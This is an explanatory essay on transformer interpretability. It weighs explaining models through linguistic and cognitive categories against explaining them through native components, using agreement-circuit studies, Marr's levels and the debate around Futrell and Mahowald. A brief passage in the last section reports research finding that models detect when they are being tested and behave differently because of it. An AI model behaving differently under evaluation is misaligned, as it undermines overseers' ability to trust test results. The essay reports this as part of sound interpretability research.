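# Should transformers be interpreted through human linguistic and cognitive categories or through their own components?

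## What can serve as a unit when a transformer is interpreted?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network first described in 2017. Interpretability research tries to explain how such a network turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Anyone with a copy of a model can print every number in it, but a printout of billions of multiplications doesn't explain how the model works. Anyone who wants a shorter account has to choose its basic items, the units of interpretation. Some researchers take these units from linguistics, psychology or everyday speech, and explain a model with human categories such as "plural", "subject" or "belief". Others start from the model's components, such as its attention heads and neurons.

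### From tokens to a next-word probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" has five. The model uses these tokens to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for "decoder-only" transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of this design, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

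The network first looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table (2,048 numbers in Pythia-1B, a small open model used as the example below). This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. A stack of layers then adds to the residual stream, and each layer has two parts.

The attention heads come first. A head working at one position compares the vector there with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. It multiplies each of those vectors by a matrix of its own, takes their weighted sum and adds the result to the residual stream. The feed-forward layer follows, and it handles one position at a time. One matrix turns the residual vector into a longer list of numbers (8,192 in Pythia-1B), a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second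 matrix turns the list back into a vector for the stream. Each entry in the long list is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. In symbols, for position $i$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}_h(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Some models compute the two parts side by side instead of in sequence. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities.

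*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized this view of the network. Because every part only adds to the stream, the logit of "are" is a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the original token vector, once the analyst has accounted for a rescaling step called layer normalization. So it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed to "are". Feed-forward layers treat each position separately, while heads also use information from earlier positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out. The plural in "keys" can therefore influence the word after "cabinet" only if some head carries that information forward.

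### Grammatical categories and cognitive constructs

A grammatical category is a class or role that a grammar assigns to words and phrases. One is number, which in English is singular or plural. Another is subject, although linguists more strictly call it a grammatical relation because it is a phrase's role in relation to a verb. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, however many words separate them. *Under the Hood* (2018), by Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, uses this rule as its test case. An "attractor" is a noun of the opposite number that comes between the main noun and the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the attractor is "cabinet", and a model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "is" instead of "are".

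A cognitive construct is something psychologists posit to explain behaviour but cannot observe directly. One example is working memory, which holds a few items while a person is using them. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, list it among the things that behaviourist psychology, which admitted only stimuli and responses, could not explain. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) applies another construct, the memory of particular events in one's own past, to language models. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) applies metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. Both papers use psychological terms, but they examine the residual stream and what the components add to it, as studies of circuits do.

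### Which parts, and which words

The question in the title is therefore two questions. Which parts of the model should researchers measure and change, and what vocabulary should they use to describe what those parts do? Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, separate the two. They distinguish native components (neurons and heads) from abstractions that researchers build on top of them, such as circuits, which are groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour. They use "concept" to mean the human-readable description that someone attaches to any of these.

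In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B pairs of sentences about keys and a cabinet that differ only in "key" or "keys". They measured the model's preference for the right verb form as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong forms. It averaged 3.48, which makes the right form roughly thirty times as probable as the wrong one. When they replaced the output of a single head, head 7 in layer 13, with its average over many sentences, the preference fell to 1.15, a loss of 67 per cent. When they instead replaced the head's output with the one it produces for the other sentence in the pair, the preference moved 68 per cent of the way to its value for that sentence.

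One could describe this as head 7 in layer 13 moving information from position 2 to position 5, or as the verb agreeing with its subject. Both descriptions would be right, and neither implies the other. The first identifies a component and a route but not what the information is. The second describes the resulting behaviour, and would be just as true if another head moved the information.

They also generalise differently. Put an adjective before "cabinet" and the last position is 6, so the first statement needs rewording while the second stands. That is a real advantage, because Yao and colleagues found that a circuit of this head and 18 neurons had about as much influence on agreement across relative clauses and in sentences from Wikipedia as in the sentences they had built it from. On the other hand, the circuit failed when they appended an adverb to the template, and nothing in the word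 "subject" would lead anyone to expect that. The grammatical statement also misses a change during training. After 2,000 training steps the model already got 99 per cent of the pairs right, but at that stage it relied mainly on two heads in layer 15. Layer 13 took over later. (Even in the finished model Yao and colleagues do not regard their circuit as the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.)

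In practice, most descriptions combine human categories with the model's own components. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, report that one attention head in Gemma 2B, a Google model, writes a signal for the grammatical category "subject number" into the residual stream. They took the direction that separates singular from plural subjects in English and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural Spanish verbs. The grammatical category helped here because a description purely in terms of positions and heads would have given no particular reason to try Spanish.

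### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems, and interpretability researchers often borrow them. In Davies and Khakzar's account, the level of computational theory describes the system's goal in terms of which inputs it should turn into which outputs. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system encodes those inputs and outputs and what procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The level of implementation describes how a physical or software medium carries out that procedure.

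For subject-verb agreement, the top level is the rule of favouring "are" over "is" after a plural subject. At the middle level, Yao and colleagues propose a minimal procedure in which the model registers the subject's number, carries it to the position where it predicts the verb, and favours the matching form. The bottom level lists the parts involved, which are ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the position of the prediction.

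Most of the dispute about units concerns the middle level. Davies and Khakzar point out that, without further interpretation, a description of a trained network at this level is trivial, because the representations are just the vectors and the algorithm is the whole computation. That description fits every transformer, so it doesn't help explain any particular one. Researchers have to add something, and human categories are the obvious candidates. But a category can be correct at the top level and wrong at the middle one. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is also the first noun. A model that carried forward the grammatical number of the first noun would obey the agreement rule in this sentence without distinguishing subjects from anything else. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether "subject" describes the model's procedure or only the task that the procedure accomplishes.

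### Reading a property and changing it

There are two broad ways to look for a property inside a model. One is to read it from the activations. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict, say, the part of speech of each word in "The cat meows for dinner". They can also read attention weights. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) starts from four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had labelled as subject-verb heads. A head received this label if its largest attention weight at a verb fell on the verb's subject at least 10 per cent more often than predicted by a simple baseline, which assumes that the subject is the word just before the verb. This criterion measures where a head attends, but not whether the head has any effect on the verb.

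The other way is to change an activation and see what happens to the output, which is called a causal intervention. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) describes a common form of it. Run the model on two prompts with different subjects and store the output of one head from the first run. Insert it into the second run, and measure how far the logit of the first prompt's verb goes up. Do this for every head, and the result is a map of which heads matter. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, write the general quantity as an indirect effect:

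$$\text{IE} = m(V = v \mid x) - m(\text{do}(V = v') \mid x)$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the preference for "are", and $v$ is the value the part $V$ takes naturally on input $x$. The "do" means the experimenter has forced $V$ to another value $v'$.

Changing an activation gives stronger evidence than probing it, because a probe can find information that no later layer uses. But the result depends on what replaces the original value. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, shows this. When they swapped the number of the subject, they saw no consistent pattern among the heads across different sentence structures. When they set heads to zero instead, a head in the bottom layer always came out as important. They concluded that structural information was probably spread over many heads in the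 upper layers. Five years later, Yao and colleagues found most of the effect in one head. The two studies used different methods, so their results need not conflict, but one clearly can't assume that a given model has a single agreement head.

### The candidate parts

Mueller and colleagues also give the fullest list of parts that can be used to explain a model. They call these parts mediators because each lies between input and output in a causal chain. The table follows their assessment, and its counts come from the dimensions of Pythia-1B.

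| Part | How many in Pythia-1B | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 16 | Easy to test every one; sometimes enough for editing a model | All information passes through it, so it is hard to say what it does |
| Attention head | 128 | Easy to list; connects different positions | Usually has several functions; other heads may compensate for a change |
| Neuron | 131,072 in the feed-forward layers | Fine-grained and discrete | Often responds to unrelated things |
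| Set of neurons | Too many to search | Can capture a concept that several neurons share | Members still respond to unrelated things |
| Direction or subspace of the activations | Infinitely many | Fine-grained, often easier to understand, allows precise control | Needs training to find; may not be faithful to the original model |

Only the last row describes a unit that isn't part of the network's own architecture. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, and the weights usually come from a probe or from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. A researcher studying "the model's own components" may therefore be describing the model's activations in coordinates that come from outside the model. The table is also incomplete. Mueller and colleagues mention features that a network stores in the length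 of a vector instead of its direction, and add that hardly anyone has studied such cases systematically.

A good unit takes up little of the network, covers many inputs, explains the behaviour in question and little else, and is faithful to what the original model does. These criteria conflict, and the best compromise depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a model does something but has no hypothesis could start with directions from a method such as a sparse autoencoder. Someone who already has a hypothesis could search for the subspace that fits it. For editing a model, a whole layer may be enough.

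This table has no row for "subject" or "belief" because they are not parts of the network. Mueller and colleagues' scheme treats them as variables in a simple causal model of the task, and the researcher then matches parts of the network to those variables. The resulting claim links a human category to a component, and it can be wrong about either one.

### Two communities

Even if the choice of parts and the choice of words are separate, people treat them as one choice between two camps, largely for historical reasons. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to study the same models while having little contact with each other.

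The first group came from language research and began publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks around 2016. The early analyses were mostly of recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. Members of the group started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference in computational linguistics had a track for this work.

The second group began with images. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published a series of posts on "circuits" in vision models. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, then the dominant method, which highlight the pixels that matter for a classification. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021 with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. They said they aimed to reverse-engineer a transformer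 as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Newcomers to the group often came from outside language research, and many worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 the group published largely on blogs and forums, where the first group rarely looked. When the two groups did meet, language researchers complained that the others were rediscovering methods already published.

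They had a point, because the first group had been studying components all along. By 2019 its members had linked attention heads in the language model BERT to syntactic relations and individual neurons to sentiment and syntax. Nor did they only read from activations. Mueller and colleagues count *Under the Hood* among the first signs of the present wave of causal work, since its authors trained a probe in 2018 and then used it to alter the network's activations. (Looking inside is older still: the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, also inspected each weight of a small network and asked whether the solution matched human intuition.)

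The groups differ in emphasis. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that methods no longer tell the groups' papers apart, so they sort papers by their authors' background and professional networks. Language researchers are still more likely to use linguistics and formal language theory, while circuits researchers are more likely to study how components interact and how to split activations into features. Even that difference is fading. For example, Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head that explains subject-verb agreement, which language researchers had used since 2016 to test what neural networks learn about syntax.

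## Why explain a model with the categories of linguistics and cognitive science?

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who work with language models, make the fullest recent case for human categories in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They argue that linguistic theory describes what these models do, even though nobody built the theory into them. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with 25 commentaries and a response. Most of the exchange concerns what linguists can learn about people from models, but several of the arguments bear on whether linguistics can explain models.

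### Subjects and beliefs as real patterns

Futrell and Mahowald think that a jumble of structures inside a model probably produces subject-verb agreement, and that these structures may match "grammatical subject" or "number" only roughly. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a rough match doesn't make the grammatical terms wrong or mean that we should describe the network instead.

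Dennett imagined aliens who can predict everything people do from atomic physics. They can work out that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they don't know that the person wants coffee and believes the shop sells it. Their theory is accurate but suffers from "cumbersomeness, lack of generality, and unwanted detail". Anyone with the concept of belief can make the same prediction from very little information. Dennett calls such a regularity a real pattern. On his view, the concept of belief is justified because it supports predictions, including predictions about what the person would have done if things had been different, and it needn't match any single thing in the brain. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a response to commentaries, repeats Dennett's example that people believe the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having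 thought about it.

"Grammatical subject" would have the same standing in a model. The weights and activations are at the bottom of the scheme, circuits that approximately compute properties such as whether a word is singular and a subject are above them, and the grammar is at the top. A parallel stack for people runs from biology through psycholinguistic theories to the same grammar, so a linguist's term can apply to both models and people even where the mechanisms differ. The argument isn't limited to grammar, and could justify using "working memory" to explain a model in the same way.

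The analogy shows that a concept can explain behaviour without a matching mechanism, but not that any particular concept explains a language model. People have used "belief" to predict each other for thousands of years. "Subject" has no such record with transformers, so researchers still have to show that it helps predict what they do.

In *The language of real patterns*, the philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman (2026) accept the general idea but ask whether the patterns are in the sentences that speakers and models produce or in the cognition that produces them. They also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have the levels reversed. Another of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules (a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, for instance). Moving shapes called gliders appear on the grid, and an observer can predict their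 path without following each cell. The simple, discrete rules are at the bottom, and the complicated behaviour is above them. If language worked like this, formal grammar would be the underlying machinery instead of a convenient summary. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are the better comparison, because language is messy underneath in both brains and models.

For interpretability, it matters whether the pattern that "subject" describes lies in the model or only in the sentences. If it lies only in the sentences, "subject" correctly describes the model's output, which is Marr's top level, but leaves open how the model produces that output.

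### What human text gives a model reason to encode

A language model learns by adjusting its weights so that the actual next token becomes more probable. This amounts to learning to compress text. With the best possible code, a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to write down (this quantity is its surprisal), so a whole text takes

$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

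Suppose the next word must be either "is" or "are". A model that gives them equal probability has a loss of one bit on that word. In the sentences about keys and a cabinet, Pythia-1B favoured the right form by about thirty to one on average, and at those odds the loss is 0.05 bits. Keeping track of the subject's number therefore reduces the loss by almost a bit at every such verb, and training pushes the model towards such reductions.

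Futrell and Mahowald conclude that linguistic structure, to the extent that it is real, helps a model compress text. They borrow an example from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. The fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144144..., and anyone who notices the repeating 144 can tell that the millionth decimal is 4 without working out the ones before it. The digits of pi offer no such shortcut. The success of language models suggests that language is more like the fraction than like pi, and a grammar describes some of the shortcuts. The argument might also extend to cognitive constructs, since what people believe and want affects what they write.

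But it only gives a model reason to find some compact description, which may not be the one linguists use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines the wider presumption that a network trained to predict sequences will discover what lies behind them. It gives a trained model a little data on a new task and looks at how the model extrapolates. A model that had absorbed Newtonian mechanics, for example, should extrapolate in ways that fit Newton's forces. The tests exposed deficiencies. In a board game, the models seemed to extrapolate from the legal next moves in a position instead of from the position itself. Knowing the legal moves is enough for predicting moves. By the same logic, a next-word predictor needs to distinguish two sentence openings only if they tend to continue differently.

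*Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English* (Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson, 2026) describes a harder case from Icelandic. In certain sentences, an adjective must take the gender of the noun after it, not that of the subject before it. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the correct sentences and 0.3 per cent of the incorrect ones. Of the language models tested, all state of the art in 2024, the best reached 57 per cent accuracy and almost all the others scored below chance. Yet the researchers found no counterexample to the rule in a tagged collection of about 2.6 billion words of Icelandic text, and they estimate that children learn it after hearing at most twenty million. Evidently, a model can fail to learn a rule that human text follows without exception. Newer models may do better, and the developers of the tested models concentrated on English,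 but one would not have predicted the failure from the training argument alone.

Futrell and Mahowald have a further reason to expect models to arrive at something like the linguists' structures. They think using language is a problem that has to satisfy many constraints at once. Such problems have few solutions, so different systems that solve them should resemble each other, whereas an easy problem like sorting a list can be solved in scores of ways. Resnik (2026), in *Are language models models?*, and Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the levels of analysis*, doubt that similar behaviour is much evidence of similar processing steps.

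Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject this whole line of reasoning. They argue that language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, and that text is only its linear external form. Models analyse the probabilities of strings, so they "do not form structures that determine meaning". If this is right, anyone who applies a linguist's category to a model is mistaken about what the category refers to.

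Futrell and Mahowald use the term "String Statistics Strawman" for the view that a model trained on strings can learn only the statistics of strings. Training on strings doesn't limit a system to representing strings, any more than hearing a stream of sound limits a child to representing sounds. A system can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical. For example, a probabilistic context-free grammar attaches a probability to each rule for building phrases out of smaller phrases. These arguments show that a model could contain hierarchical structure, but experiments are needed to find out whether one does.

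Bolhuis and colleagues also object to the energy that models consume, the amount of text they need and their ability to learn languages that no human could. These objections concern whether a model tells us anything about children. Someone could accept them all and still explain a model's choice of "are" by saying that the subject is plural. Using models to study people also requires different evidence from using linguistic categories to explain models. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that models can test claims about what is possible, such as the claim that nobody could acquire language without innate knowledge of it, even if their structure doesn't match that of human cognition. Explaining a model's internals with "subject" requires some match between the category and the model, whether or not the model resembles a human brain.

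### Sentence pairs that isolate a category

To find out which part of a model carries grammatical number, an experimenter has to change the number and keep everything else the same. Comparing the probabilities of unrelated sentences doesn't work. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns a probability of about $2^{-49}$ to "Snails died the old" and about $2^{-55}$ to "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

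Linguists have long used minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one respect, as controls. Even then, the result depends on which members of a pair one compares. Futrell and Mahowald show GPT-2's probabilities for "is" and "are" after singular and plural subjects. When they compared the two verbs after the same words, the correct verb was more probable for every plural subject but for only 79 per cent of the singular ones. When they compared the same verb after a singular and a plural subject, "is" was more probable in the correct context every time, and "are" in 95 per cent of cases. GPT-2 was therefore sensitive to the singular in every pair, but in some pairs it gave "are" the higher probability after both subjects. A researcher who made only the first comparison might have concluded that GPT-2 was weak on singulars and searched inside the network for the reason a singular signal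 was missing.

Experiments on a model's internals depend on the same designs. When Yao and colleagues inserted one head's output from a plural sentence into a singular one, the result was meaningful because the sentences differed only in "key" and "keys". In their response, Futrell and Mahowald list other linguistic phenomena that have guided their work on models, including case marking and garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first analysis. They say that anyone who wants to understand how language works in a model has to use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them".

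They see the alternative as pessimism about whether models can be explained at all. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for telling whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. They also quote Hendrycks and Hiscott, who warned in 2025 that a terabyte-sized model might have no explanation short enough for people to follow.

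The argument is persuasive for agreement and other well-studied behaviour. Anyone explaining a model's choice between "is" and "are" without the concept of number would soon have to reinvent it. But a researcher could avoid both pessimism and reinvention by finding a distinction that the model uses and linguists have never needed. A sentence pair designed to isolate number will not reveal such a distinction. A pair can also isolate less than it seems to. On some parts of BLiMP, a large collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, a program that only counts short sequences of words does fairly well, so good scores there are weak evidence that a model has learned grammar.

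Linguists also disagree about which constructs to offer interpretability researchers. Some of the best-known evidence of syntax in models is that geometric relations between word vectors mirror the links between pairs of words in a sentence. Murphy, Morosi and colleagues (2026) dismiss this evidence in *Machine yearning* because they think that syntax consists of phrases nested inside phrases and that links between words are only a projection of this deeper structure. Researchers can mostly avoid this disagreement if they borrow categories such as "subject" and "plural", but not if they look for a syntactic tree, because the rival theories assign different trees to the same sentence. Futrell and Mahowald see the disagreement as an opportunity, since experiments on models could show which theory's relations are more prominent inside them.

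### Predicting new sentences

A rule such as "the verb agrees with its subject" applies to sentences that nobody has written yet, whereas a list of the heads and neurons active on one sentence describes only that sentence. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text where the subject and verb were always next to each other. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets", but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Two rules fit such text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or with the noun just before it. When tested on the kind of sentence missing from their training, the models favoured "is", the form that matches the subject.

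The linguistic category made the right prediction this time, but it failed in an earlier study. Recurrent networks that had learned to turn statements into questions followed a rule based on word order, where a linguist would expect one based on sentence structure. Futrell and Mahowald point out that a different, more realistic training objective led to the structural rule on the same data. We can't tell from the category "subject" alone that the training objective matters. To predict when the category will apply, we have to know something about the network and how it learned.

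The argument also relies on too easy a comparison. It works against a bare list of active parts but has much less force against a good circuit explanation, which describes what each part contributes and how the parts work together. A good circuit explanation also makes predictions. For example, Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit carried over to relative clauses.

### Grammar as an algorithm

Two commentators think Futrell and Mahowald claim too little for linguistic theory. The target article treats the success of language models as support for usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from the statistics of use. McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, replies that a network can also embody a formal theory, and that he and his colleagues have built such networks. They took an account of syllables from Optimality Theory, a formalism that describes languages as different rankings of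 the same constraints. They trained a network on many artificial languages that the account allows, which gave it a bias toward languages of that kind. It could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas a standard network needed 20,000.

McCoy suggests that existing language models might have acquired parts of such theories without anyone intending it, perhaps from the computer code in their training data. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and would count it as a striking victory for formal grammar, but they want to see it demonstrated. They don't consider the models' success evidence for it.

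The formal theory in McCoy's experiment rules some languages out completely, but the network could still learn them with far more data. A sharp distinction in the theory therefore became a gradual one in the network. McCoy offers Marr's levels as one way to reconcile the two descriptions, with the discrete theory at the computational level and the gradual network at the algorithmic level. A graded representation of "subject" in a model's activations would therefore not by itself refute a theory in which a word either is a subject or isn't.

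The philosopher Raphaël Millière agrees that linguistic structure is a real pattern, but argues in *Keeping it real* (2026) that this label leaves out what is distinctive about a grammar. The notion of a real pattern is deliberately broad and covers many stable statistical regularities, while a grammar traditionally makes a stronger claim about the steps that build and transform structures. He expects interpretability to show which algorithm of this kind a model uses. A researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model with variables such as the subject's number, the attractor's number and the verb form, then looks for a part of the activations that behaves like one of the variables. Swapping that part between two sentences should change the verb exactly as the algorithm predicts. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) still found little overlap between causal probing in computational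 linguistics and mechanistic interpretability, and expected the latter to show in much finer detail whether models implement syntactic rules.

Futrell and Mahowald support the programme but doubt that its answers will be so clean, because computation in these networks is distributed and a flexible enough interpretability method can find structure that isn't there. They add that brains won't reveal neat algorithms either, so if linguistic competence required a circuit that computes a function exactly, people would lack it too. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B partly supports both views, since it follows a recognisable procedure but carries only part of the signal.

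### What would count against the real-patterns view

If a pattern can be real whatever the mechanism, it isn't obvious what discovery inside a model could count against it. Futrell and Mahowald offer a thought experiment about c-command, a relation between positions in the tree that linguists draw for a sentence. They imagine a neuron that is positive whenever the first word of a pair c-commands the second, and negative otherwise. They would take this as compelling evidence that the relation is useful for processing English. But if a search found no trace of c-command, they say the method may have missed it, models may manage without something that people need, or perhaps neither needs it. A failed search wouldn't show which of these is true, so it would hardly count against the category.

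As a claim about behaviour, though, the view can fail, because a real pattern has to make the description shorter. Take $n$ choices between two verb forms. Written out one by one they cost $n$ bits. With a rule that correctly predicts a share $a$ of them, the cost is roughly

$$L(\text{rule}) + n\left[-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)\right]$$

where $L(\text{rule})$ is the length of the rule itself. If a rule gets 99 per cent of a thousand choices right, the second term is 81 bits and the rule is clearly worth stating. At 57 per cent, the accuracy of the best model in Icelandic, it is 986 bits. The saving of 14 bits would not pay for writing the rule down. The Icelandic agreement rule is a real pattern in the behaviour of Icelanders and not in that of the model.

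A category can also fail because another description predicts the model's behavior equally well. Nefdt and Ladyman stress that on Dennett's account a pattern must play a non-redundant role in prediction. If "the first noun" predicted a model's verbs as well as "the subject" did, across sentences where the two differ, the grammatical term would add nothing. Exceptions can also weaken the case for a category. Critics of language models compare them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles with which astronomers could fit any planetary motion. A grammatical description that needs a new clause for adverbs and another for plural attractors is open to the same complaint, and each clause lengthens $L(\text{rule})$.

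When one category fails to explain a model, a linguist can always propose another. The Icelandic models, for example, often made the adjective agree with the subject, which is also a grammatical category but the wrong one for these sentences. So no experiment will refute the use of linguistic categories in general. An experiment can refute only a claim about a specific category in a specific model, and only if the researcher states the claim before seeing the results.

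*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "mechanistic" for explanations that are falsifiable, causal and about real entities inside the model. The category "subject" doesn't meet this standard if it only summarises the model's output. It could meet it if a researcher specified which activations represent the subject's number and predicted what would happen when they change. Because any network implements any algorithm under a contrived enough mapping, Millière also requires that the mapping between algorithm and network be simple, and that the predictions hold for new interventions and for sentences unlike those in the training data. If those predictions failed while the model still chose the right verbs, "subject" would still describe a real pattern in its sentences, but the proposed mechanism would be wrong.

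## Why start from distinctions that are the model's own?

Experiments built around human categories can miss distinctions that only the model makes. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should look for these distinctions directly. They call a distinction a xeno-representation if a model represents and uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. The term concerns a model's internal organisation, not its intelligence or goals. A model could be far better than people at mathematics, or have aims that nobody wanted, and people could still describe that ability or those aims in ordinary words.

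### Labels chosen in advance

Most methods for finding a property inside a model require someone to name it first. To train a probe for plural nouns, someone has to mark which nouns are plural. Contrast methods compare a model's activations on two sets of texts, which someone has to sort. Persona vectors, which are directions in activation space linked to character traits, start from a description of a trait in English. Researchers use the description to construct cases that should or shouldn't bring the trait out, then compute the direction. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but researchers commonly judge its features by whether a person can say what they respond to, so unnamed features still tend to drop out later in the process.

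Pierucci and colleagues note that a network could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet interpretability studies keep finding sentiment, truth, refusal and syntax. They compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in so large a universe. They suspect that these findings reflect where researchers have looked more than what models contain.

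There is another explanation, and they accept it too. Models learn mostly from human text, so they should pick up many human categories. Both explanations predict that searches for human categories will succeed, which means that a long list of successes can't decide between them. Searches without labels are more informative. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe early work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers went through the neurons of recurrent networks by hand. They found neurons that tracked quotes, brackets, negation and the length of the line. Most of these are familiar. Line length isn't a category of grammar, but anyone can understand it. (Inspection by hand has a bias of its own, since people notice the patterns they recognise.)

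Models can also learn from rewards, not just from human text. In one experiment that Pierucci and colleagues cite, Lee, Cho and Kiela pretrained agents to communicate in human language and then rewarded them only for success at a non-linguistic task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to them. The experiment examined messages rather than internal representations, but it suggests that training pushes models less strongly towards human categories when it rewards something else.

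Even where a label exists, it may lump together things that vary separately in the model. "Evaluation awareness", for example, means a model's ability to tell a test from real use. According to Pierucci and colleagues, experiments suggest that three things are partly independent: detecting a test, behaving differently because of it, and having an internal representation of it that researchers can steer. Someone who looks for evaluation awareness as a single thing could find one of these and mistake it for all three.

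### Anthropomorphic assumptions

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, object to human analogies more broadly. They measured how often computer science abstracts describe a system or model as if it were a person. They used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of the noun, and counted an abstract if a human pronoun was more probable in at least one sentence. Among papers on large language models, the share rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024. In an older collection of papers on language processing, interpretability had one of the three highest rates of any topic.

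A pronoun count can't show that the wording did any harm. For that, Ibrahim and Cheng rely on examples, which they group under five assumptions:

- Human-like methods are the best way for a model to do a task.
- A safe model has to reason explicitly about human values.
- Tests of a model's abilities should resemble tests for people.
- Human-like behaviour in a model calls for human judgements about intention and fault.
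- People's exchanges with a model resemble conversations with each other.

The assumption about intention and fault matters most for interpretability. For example, a model's confident false statements are usually called "hallucinations", but the model produces them the same way it produces true statements, by predicting the next token, and the reader judges the result. Someone who searches a network for the mechanism of hallucination might be looking for a distinction that only the reader makes.

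The most useful alternative Ibrahim and Cheng describe comes from McCoy and colleagues, who started from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next word. They predicted that the probability of a task or an example would affect how well a model handles it, and found failures of this kind even in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. An exam designed for people would have no reason to vary the probability of the text. McCoy and colleagues made this finding by starting from the model, and could still explain it in plain English. Ibrahim and Cheng don't reject human analogies, which they credit with inspiring attention mechanisms and the practice of asking a model to write out its reasoning.

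### Locating a representation before naming it

Pierucci and colleagues use $M$ for the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and $H$ for the part of $M$ that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the remainder:

$$X = M \setminus H$$

Human concepts that the model doesn't represent lie outside the scheme.

A search for members of $X$ can't begin with their meaning, so Pierucci and colleagues separate designating a representation from interpreting it. Designating it means specifying which internal structure is being studied, by its coordinates, an identifier or the procedure that isolates it, and interpreting it means explaining in human terms what it distinguishes. For example, "Head 7 in layer 13" designates part of Pythia-1B, while "it carries the subject's number" interprets it. Designation can come first, as it did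 when TweetyBERT, a network trained on unlabeled recordings of canary song, picked out notes, syllables and phrases, although nobody can translate the song.

They propose three tests for a candidate structure. It must appear reproducibly across contexts. Changing it must have a specific effect on later computation or on the output, beyond what a change of the same size in a random direction would cause. Attempts to interpret it must give weak or unstable answers while the structure stays the same. They also want researchers to find a candidate on one set of data and test it on another with a fixed procedure, because searching many structures and outcomes will produce some striking pairs by chance.

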